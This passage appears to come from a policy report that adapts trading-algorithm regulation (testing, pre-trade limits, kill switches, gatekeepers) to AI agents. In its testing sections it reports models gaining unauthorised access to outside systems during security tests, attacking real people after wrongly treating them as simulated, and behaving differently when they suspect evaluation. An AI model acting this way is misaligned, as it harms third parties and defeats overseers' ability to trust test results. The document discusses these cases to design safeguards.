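RTS 6 requires new tests after a "material change" or "substantial update" but defines neither term. In 2026, ESMA described both as any modification that may alter an algorithm's behaviour, its risk profile or its compliance with the rules. It listed six kinds of change after which firms should consider retesting. Each has a close equivalent for an AI agent:

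| Kind of change | ESMA's examples from trading | Equivalent for a refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Decision rules | How the algorithm sets price, timing or quantity | New instructions on when to pay |
| Execution | Order types, or how the algorithm splits orders | Vouchers instead of bank transfers |
| Scope | New instruments, exchanges or asset classes | A new country |
| Risk controls | Thresholds, alerts or the emergency stop | A higher payment limit |
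| Outside dependencies | A new provider or data feed | A new model supplier or warehouse database |
| Learning components | Retraining a machine-learning component | The supplier retrains the model |

ESMA's wording is broad, because almost any change to a program "may" alter its behaviour. RTS 6 makes this manageable by requiring a person designated by senior management to review each material change before it goes live, in proportion to the change's size. But the firm still decides which changes are material, and a firm in a hurry has a reason to classify a change as minor.

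Gradual change, which ESMA also warned about, is harder to catch. Suppose a firm adjusts an algorithm every week, and each adjustment makes its typical order 2 percent larger. No single step looks important, but after a year the orders are 2.8 times their original size. The firm would miss this if it compared each version only with the previous week's, so it should compare each one with the last version that passed a full test.

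### Capacity, staged release and sign-off for agents

Capacity tests also suit AI agents, but for seasonal businesses they should look back at least a year. A retailer that tested its refund agent in November under the trading rule would look back only to May. If the busiest hour since then had brought 3,000 requests, the agent would need to handle 6,000 an hour, but returns after Christmas might bring 10,000. The test should also check what the agent does when other systems slow down. If the warehouse database does not respond, for example, the agent should wait rather than pay the refund.

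Staged release is even more useful for agents than for trading programs, because tests before release are less likely to find every fault. If the retailer limited a new refund agent to 50 payments a night of up to €50 each, it could lose at most €2,500 a night. The faulty French agent paid out €81,000 in three hours. It was already in use and had only been given new instructions, so the limits should apply after a material change as well as at first release. The payment system should enforce them, since an agent may exceed a limit set only in its instructions.

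The sign-off requirement for trading algorithms needs little change to work for AI agents. The person who authorises a release should see the test results, understand them and have the authority to refuse. If a manager who cannot understand the results signs, investigators could identify who approved the release, but the agent would be no safer.

A separate test environment is harder to arrange for an AI agent, because the agent may act on the outside world during the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The test instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts,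 but the search missed the fourth, which dated from January 2026 and was discovered only in August.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave agents internet access to imitate a real attacker's tools, and in a few runs the agents acted against real people. According to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its riskiest security tests, tightened internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. It resumed most of its testing about two months after reporting the incident. A law that requires companies to test agents should therefore also require them to confirm that the test environment is isolated and to monitor tests as they run.

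### Tasks that no test set covers

A trading program receives prices and other market data, and sends, changes or cancels orders. Its testers cannot try every combination of inputs, but they know what kinds to expect. People can ask an AI agent for almost anything, in any words, and it may combine its tools in ways that nobody planned.

An agent can pass a long test without an error and still make many mistakes in use. If it handles 1,000 independent test requests without a mistake, its true error rate could still be as high as about 0.3 percent, at the usual 95 percent level of confidence. (This limit is roughly three divided by the number of tests.) At that rate, an agent that handles 20,000 requests a day would make about 60 mistakes a day but have about a 5 percent chance of passing the test. To show with the same confidence that it makes no more than one mistake a day, the company would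 need about 60,000 tests without an error. These estimates hold only if the test requests resemble the real ones.

ESMA's idea of testing for outcomes helps here. A company cannot list everything customers might ask a refund agent, but it can list a few things the agent must never do, such as pay when the warehouse has no record of a return. It can then block such payments with a control outside the model and test that control thoroughly. The control is an ordinary program with a small number of possible inputs, so the methods in RTS 6 suit it. This approach works less well for a general assistant, because the same action, such as deleting a file, may be right for one user and disastrous for another.

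### Models that suspect they are being tested

An ordinary program can behave differently during a test, as the software in Volkswagen's diesel cars did during emissions checks, but somebody has to write code for that, and an inspector can look for the code. An AI model can detect that a situation looks artificial without anyone writing code for that. This ability is known as evaluation awareness.

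A model can suspect that it is being tested without acting differently. Anthropic examined the internal activity of its Claude Mythos 5.2 model for signs that the model had treated a situation as a test and let that affect a real choice. It found such signs in 43 percent of audit transcripts, compared with 36 percent for another of its models, Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports these figures and criticises the company for giving little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, a regulator cannot tell how far to discount a good test result. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

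A model can also mistake reality for a test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) studied the incident at AISI, in which Mythos 5, an earlier Anthropic model, tried to attack real people unconnected to its task. When the situation was recreated, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results.

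Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model seems to think the situation isn't real. Good behaviour deserves less weight, because the model may be behaving well only for the test. A registration law should therefore allow a failed test to block a release, but still require limits and monitoring after a model passes. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, which makes the limits even more important.

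Evaluation awareness is probably a less serious problem for a retailer than for a company that develops models. The retailer can test its agent on real past requests, which look like ordinary work. A developer that wants to know whether a model would break into another company's systems has to invent a situation, and the model may notice that it is a test. The retailer should still check a random sample of live decisions after release. If 0.2 percent of refunds are wrong in tests but 2 percent are wrong in live use, the tests understate the agent's error rate, whether or not evaluation awareness is the reason.

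### A model that changes every month

A trading firm normally decides when to update its own software, but a company that rents an AI model may find that the supplier has changed it. Trading firms have had a milder form of this problem. Some told ESMA that they could not be sure an unregulated supplier had tested its algorithms properly, and that intellectual property protections kept them from getting the code and data they needed to test the algorithms themselves.

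Suppose the retailer's refund agent passes a full test in January, and the supplier then updates the model every month. A full test takes two people one week. After every update, the retailer runs a short automatic test, which puts 1,000 past requests through the new version and counts the decisions that differ from those of the last fully tested version. It runs a full test if more than 20 decisions differ or if the type of change clearly requires one.

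| Month | Change | Decisions that differ | Test required |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | The supplier moves the model to new servers | 2 | Short |
| March | The supplier adjusts the model's tone | 12 | Short |
| April | The supplier corrects how the model reads dates | 21 | Full |
| May | The supplier retrains the model on newer data | 6 | Full |
| June | The supplier makes the model faster, and the retailer raises the payment limit from €200 to €500 | 1 | Full |

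April's update changed only nine more decisions than March's, so the retailer would have let it through if it had compared the two months directly. The comparison with January shows how much the agent's decisions have changed since then. May's update requires a full test even though it changed few decisions, because retraining can change the model in ways that 1,000 refund requests would not reveal. In June the model hardly changes, but a mistake can now cost two and a half times as much.

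The figure of 20 is illustrative. A model's answers can vary between runs, so the retailer should first run the January version twice and count how many answers differ. The threshold has to be higher than that number. The kind of difference also matters. If the new version makes even one payment without a recorded return, the retailer should hold back the update until it knows why.

None of this is possible if the supplier changes the model without warning. The law should require suppliers to announce updates and keep the old version available long enough for customers to test the new one. Suppliers could also run the general tests once and publish the results, much as the CFTC's certificates would have allowed, so that 1,000 shops renting the same model wouldn't each have to repeat them. Each shop would still test its own instructions and permissions.

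Security fixes need an exception, because waiting a week for test results could leave a known flaw open to attackers. The retailer could switch to the corrected version as soon as it passed a short test, then return the agent to its first-release limits until it passed a full test.

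## Making brokers, exchanges and platforms enforce the rule

Tests work only if a firm is willing to run them properly and act on the results. Trading rules therefore also rely on gatekeepers, which are businesses that others must go through to act and that are legally responsible for checking them. Nobody can trade on a stock or futures exchange without joining it or going through a broker, so brokers and exchanges can stop a bad order even if the trader's own checks have failed.

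### Pre-trade controls and the power to cancel

Pre-trade controls are automatic limits that check an order before it reaches the market and can block it. RTS 6, as the European Commission adopted it, requires trading firms to use five:

- a price collar, which blocks orders priced outside a set range
- a maximum value for each order
- a maximum number of shares or contracts in each order
- a limit on the number of messages sent to an exchange
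- a throttle, which switches a strategy off after it has run a set number of times, until a designated employee switches it back on

The throttle would suit AI agents particularly well because it works without anyone judging whether a single action is wrong. A limit of 100 refunds a night would have stopped the retailer's faulty French agent after about ten minutes, when it had paid out €4,500 rather than €81,000.

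RTS 6 also requires "kill functionality", which lets a firm immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every exchange. The firm must know which algorithm, trader or client sent each order, so that it can cancel one program's orders and leave the rest. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires exchanges to set policies on their members' kill functionality and on when to suspend a member's access.

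Cancelling orders does not reverse trades that have already gone through. Stopping an AI agent would leave even more to deal with, because its scheduled payments might still go out and any agents it had started might keep working. A kill switch for an agent should therefore also cancel its pending actions, stop the agents it started and revoke its passwords.

Stopping an agent at the wrong moment can also cause harm. An agent moving patient records between databases might be stopped after deleting some from the first but before copying them to the second. RTS 6 addresses a similar problem in trading by requiring firms to be able to shut an algorithm down without creating disorderly trading.

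### Why the CFTC moved from three levels to two

The CFTC's 2015 proposal would have required controls on an AT Person's algorithmic orders at the trading firm, the broker and the exchange. Many commenters called this redundant and costly. Virtu, a trading firm, generally supported several layers of controls but warned that they could create risk if each business set its limits independently, because traders could not predict which orders would get through.

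Suppose a firm buys 400 contracts on one exchange and tries to sell 400 similar ones on another to protect itself against a fall in price. Its own limit is 500 contracts, but its broker's is 300. If the broker blocks only the sale, the firm is left with the risk it was trying to avoid.

The CFTC accepted this argument in 2016 and proposed two levels of risk controls. The exchange would always provide the first. An AT Person would provide the second or delegate it to a broker that agreed in writing to take it on. For everyone else who traded electronically, the broker would provide the second level.

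The agency gave two reasons for keeping more than one level. First, if one failed, another could still catch the error. Second, brokers and exchanges know different things. A broker can tell whether an order exceeds a customer's credit limit, while an exchange is more likely to notice that an order would push prices out of line. The exchange operator ICE added that some algorithmic traders sent orders through several brokers in one session. Each broker saw only its own share of the orders, so ICE thought exchanges were better placed to limit messages.

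At the 2016 roundtable, CFTC staff also raised the idea of having brokers, instead of the agency, impose the rules on customers who traded by algorithm. Banks objected to the cost, and some trading firms did not want brokers continually checking their controls. Hudson River Trading pointed out that different brokers might apply different standards. The same problem would arise if a law let companies that supply AI models set their own standards, because a customer refused by a strict supplier could go to a lax one.

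### The Market Access Rule

In the stock market, the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), usually called the Market Access Rule, works through brokers, while the CFTC's later Risk Principles rely on exchanges. The SEC's rule ended "naked" access, in which some brokers let customers use the brokers' identifiers to send orders straight to an exchange without any checks. Other brokers had relied on customers' assurances that they had their own controls.

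The SEC illustrated the danger with a faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody notices for two minutes, the program sends 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

The rule requires a broker to have controls that are "reasonably designed" to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or appear to be mistakes. The broker must keep direct and exclusive control of them, although it can assign some to a customer that is also a registered broker and is better placed to apply them. It must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify annually that they comply with the rule.

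Under the rule, the broker has to check the order whether or not the customer is registered, so it covers orders from hedge funds, insurers and private individuals alike. The SEC therefore did not have to define a new class of algorithmic traders or find its members, which were two of the hardest parts of Regulation AT. It published its proposal in January 2010 and the final rule that November. Nearly all of the 47 comment letters supported the proposal's aim.

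The rule also covers brokers' own systems, and Knight Capital broke it in 2012, about a year after brokers had to start complying. Its failure shows that a legal duty to check orders doesn't ensure that a broker checks them well. The SEC's approach also depends on supervision. Brokers were already registered and inspected, but most companies that could act as gatekeepers for AI agents have no comparable supervisor.

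### Answering for clients and for other firms' algorithms

European law makes a firm that provides direct electronic access responsible for its clients' compliance with MiFID II and the exchange's rules. Before accepting a client, the provider must review the client's ownership, intended strategies, controls and trading history. The client's orders must then pass through limits that only the provider can change, even if the client has its own. The provider must also be able to stop the client's orders and withdraw its access.

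If the client is an authorised investment firm, the client and the provider are both responsible, as ESMA explained in its 2026 briefing. If MiFID II does not cover the client, only the provider is responsible.

A client may pass its access on to its own clients. RTS 6 requires the provider to tell those clients' orders apart, but not to know who the clients are. Some large banks and brokers told ESMA in 2021 that such arrangements were common, while other respondents thought them rare. AI agents that start or hire other agents would create longer chains of access, so a gatekeeper might know the company at the start of the chain but nothing about the agent that acts.

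Under the 2026 briefing, a firm that buys or rents an algorithm remains "fully and solely responsible" for meeting the rules. Its contract with the supplier should give it access to test documents and records. The firm must also be able to suspend or terminate the algorithm's trading without the supplier's consent or help. ESMA accepts that a firm may lack direct control over some technical features. The firm can then obtain a contractual commitment from the supplier, but it still answers to the regulator if the supplier breaks that commitment.

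A law on AI agents should adopt the requirement on stopping. If a retailer can halt its refund agent only by calling the supplier's help desk, the agent may go on issuing refunds until someone answers. The retailer should itself be able to cut off the agent's access to the payment system. Making the retailer solely responsible for everything else would be less fair, because it cannot examine or fix a model it rents. Banks and trading firms usually have more technical staff and more bargaining power than retailers do.

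### Firms outside the EU

Gatekeepers give the EU some control over foreign traders. Only an authorised investment firm or bank can provide direct electronic access to an EU exchange, so when a trader in Chicago or Singapore uses that access, a European firm is responsible for its orders. But foreign high-frequency firms can also join some exchanges as members, under national rules that ESMA found vary widely.

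ESMA worried in 2021 that these differences encouraged countries to set weaker requirements. Foreign firms preferred exchanges in countries that did not require authorisation, and a country that introduced the requirement alone could put its own exchange at a disadvantage. Many respondents suggested making high-frequency firms without EU authorisation trade through an authorised access provider, acting as a "safety portal". ESMA thought the provider's checks were not enough for the fastest and most active traders, so it kept its proposal to require EU authorisation or equivalent supervision in the firm's home country. It did not expect many firms to leave, partly because they often belonged to groups that already had an authorised company in the EU.

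For slower traders, the EU has since relied more heavily on gatekeepers. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/790*, firms that trade only their own money no longer need authorisation just because they use direct electronic access, according to PwC Legal, a law firm. The directive came into force in March 2024, and member states had until September 2025 to put it into national law. Its preamble describes the gatekeeper function of access providers as "effective" and adds that the change puts European users on a more equal footing with foreign ones, who never needed authorisation under MiFID II.

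The word "effective" was optimistic, because ESMA and national regulators reported in 2025 that pre-trade controls were uneven. They did not publish separate results for access providers, but the protection a provider offers depends on the limits it sets.

The 2026 briefing applies the same approach to foreign software. If a company outside the EU supplies an algorithm and is not authorised there, the European firm that uses it is solely responsible. A law on AI agents could hold a French retailer responsible for an agent it rents from a Californian company. That would not help when a Californian company uses its own agent on French websites, because no French business is using the agent.

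### No exchange for AI agents

An exchange is an unusually good gatekeeper because it knows its members, every order on its market passes through its systems, and it can reject an order before it takes effect. No single business is in that position for AI agents, most of which act across the open internet. The table compares four kinds of business that could do part of the job.

| Gatekeeper | What it can see | What it can stop | What it misses |
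|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The customer's account, and the requests and answers that pass through its service | Every copy of the customer's agent that uses its model | Agents that use other models |
| Cloud host | Who rents the computers, how heavily they use them and where they send data | The computers, with everything else running on them | Usually, what the agent is doing |
| Payment network | Who pays whom, how much and when | A payment, before it goes through | Harm that involves no payment |
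| Large platform | Its own accounts and what they do on the platform | Requests, purchases and accounts | Anything the agent does elsewhere |

Payment networks and the banks that issue cards are the closest equivalent to an exchange. Banks have already identified their customers, and they can decline a payment before it goes through. A bank could give an agent its own card number with a spending limit, much as a broker sets limits for each client. But neither the agent in the Medicare portal nor the ones that broke into Hugging Face needed to pay for anything.

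Model providers see the most of what an agent does, since it sends its model a request before nearly every step. They can also stop an agent faster than anyone else. But a provider may also run the agent, in which case it is checking itself. In the Medicare case, OpenAI had built the model and was running the agent, so the only outside business that could have refused the agent was the website's operator. European rules on direct electronic access avoid this problem by requiring the access provider's controls to be separate from the client's.

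Cloud hosts can also stop an agent, but less precisely. A host that suspended the retailer's computers to stop a refund agent might take the whole shop offline. It makes more sense to use hosts as a last resort, or to have them help investigators find out who rented a computer.

Large platforms can limit how fast each account acts, whether a person or a program is using it. But they also have a commercial interest in excluding rivals. A shopping site that sells its own agent could block a competitor's and call it a safety measure. This is one reason Warner's AI AGENT Act would give registered providers a right of access. Few small websites can afford to build their own limits. Some pay a specialist company to filter their traffic, which is perhaps the web's closest equivalent to a broker.

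Brokers and model providers also have different incentives. A broker that guarantees a customer's trades can lose its own money if the customer can't pay, so it has a reason to set limits even without a rule. A model provider that charges by use earns more when a runaway agent keeps running. It would need a legal duty, or liability for some of the damage, to have a comparable incentive to set limits.

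That duty should match what each gatekeeper can see. A bank could reasonably be required to limit an agent's payments, but not to answer for files the agent deleted. The duty should also follow the Market Access Rule's "reasonably designed" standard, because automatic liability for every failure would encourage gatekeepers to refuse any agent they did not recognise.

### What the Bank of England said in 2026

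Financial officials have begun to consider what AI agents would mean for these controls. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026), Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that the Bank was taking a "wait and see" approach to AI. Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) reported that the Bank was running simulations of AI risks and working with other countries to understand how agents might affect trading.

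In *Agents of change*, a speech at a European Central Bank forum on 30 June, Breeden (2026) said that trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, but expected that this could change quickly. If many agents reacted to the same event in the same way, they could make a market fall faster. The Bank of England was running experimental simulations with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements to learn which design features cause agents to herd like this.

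Breeden thought it "unlikely to be realistic" to rely on a person to review everything an agent does, and said finance may need more sophisticated ways of holding people accountable. This strengthens the case for automatic limits, because a person can approve a few large payments a day but not thousands of small ones.

Breeden also mentioned kill switches that would limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She described them as one of several safeguards that the simulations could explore, but did not propose introducing them. Another was building public policy goals into what agents try to achieve.

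A market-wide off switch is at least feasible in trading, because exchanges can already halt trading, as one briefly did during the Flash Crash. AI agents on the internet have no equivalent. The closest would be for a model provider to suspend a faulty model for all its customers, which would also stop every agent that was using it safely. A hospital or payroll company that relied on the model would need a backup, so a law that let officials order a suspension should require such users to have one.

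On payments, Breeden said that people had so far used agents mainly for recommendations and completed the purchases themselves. As agents start to complete purchases, someone will have to settle how users give consent, especially for a series of purchases, and who bears the loss when a purchase is mistaken or fraudulent. Breeden also warned of "walled gardens" if AI companies and payment systems each develop their own technical standards. The Bank is helping to design the UK's next system for everyday payments and wants it to support agents. That is a good opportunity to add a marker for payments made by agents, so that banks could apply separate limits to them.

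### Models on private machines

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. If someone runs an agent built on such a model on their own computer, the developer cannot switch the agent off or recall the downloaded weights, and there is no cloud host that could shut it down.

Downloadable models may be only four to eight months behind the most advanced closed ones, and users can get around their safeguards, as Breeden noted in discussing cyberattacks. A law that relied entirely on model providers would therefore become easier to evade within a year of each major advance. It would also give customers who wanted to avoid checks a reason to switch to downloadable models.

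Trading programs have always run on private machines, and neither Regulation AT nor MiFID II tried to control who could write one. The controls work because the orders have to pass through a broker or an exchange. An agent that makes a card payment or logs in to a large platform also has to pass through a company that can check it, whether its model is rented or downloaded. The serious gap is at small websites and poorly protected servers, where it may be that no company checks the agent.

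### An unregistered agent buys tickets

Suppose a law requires companies to register before they let agents make payments without approval. A ticket reseller ignores the law. It downloads a model, runs an agent on an office computer and tells the agent to buy as many concert tickets as it can. The ticket site sells up to four tickets per account, at $80 each.

The agent starts by opening an account. The site could demand a registration number from any agent that identifies itself as one, but this agent fills in the form through an ordinary browser, as a person would. The site could still refuse it for other reasons, such as a phone number already linked to another account. If the reseller had rented its model, the provider could have asked for proof of registration earlier and refused service without it.

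The agent then pays $320 with the reseller's company card. The bank knows the company, but the purchase looks ordinary. If the law required banks to ask business customers whether they let agents make payments, the reseller would have to register or lie. The bank could also limit repeated payments, which could stop an agent that makes 25 such purchases, worth $8,000, at one shop in ten minutes.

Finally, the agent checks for returned tickets by sending the site 3,000 requests a minute. The site allows each account 60, so the agent opens 100 accounts and sends 30 from each. The site can still detect the agent by adding up the requests from accounts that share a card or a network address. ICE saw this advantage in letting exchanges count messages. But if the agent spread the 3,000 requests across 100 sites, each would receive only 30 a minute and have no reason to object. The reseller's internet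 provider would carry all the traffic, but it could not read encrypted requests and might not be able to tell that an agent was sending them.

A trader who tried something similar on a stock exchange would be stopped at the start, because no broker could lawfully provide access without controls on the orders. The ticket agent gets much further. The site and the bank have grounds to refuse it only because of how it behaves, and they would apply the same limits to a registered agent or to a person who acted as fast.

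The reseller's failure to register would matter most after the purchase. The bank's records show whose card paid for the tickets, so the regulator could identify the reseller and penalise it for running an unregistered agent.
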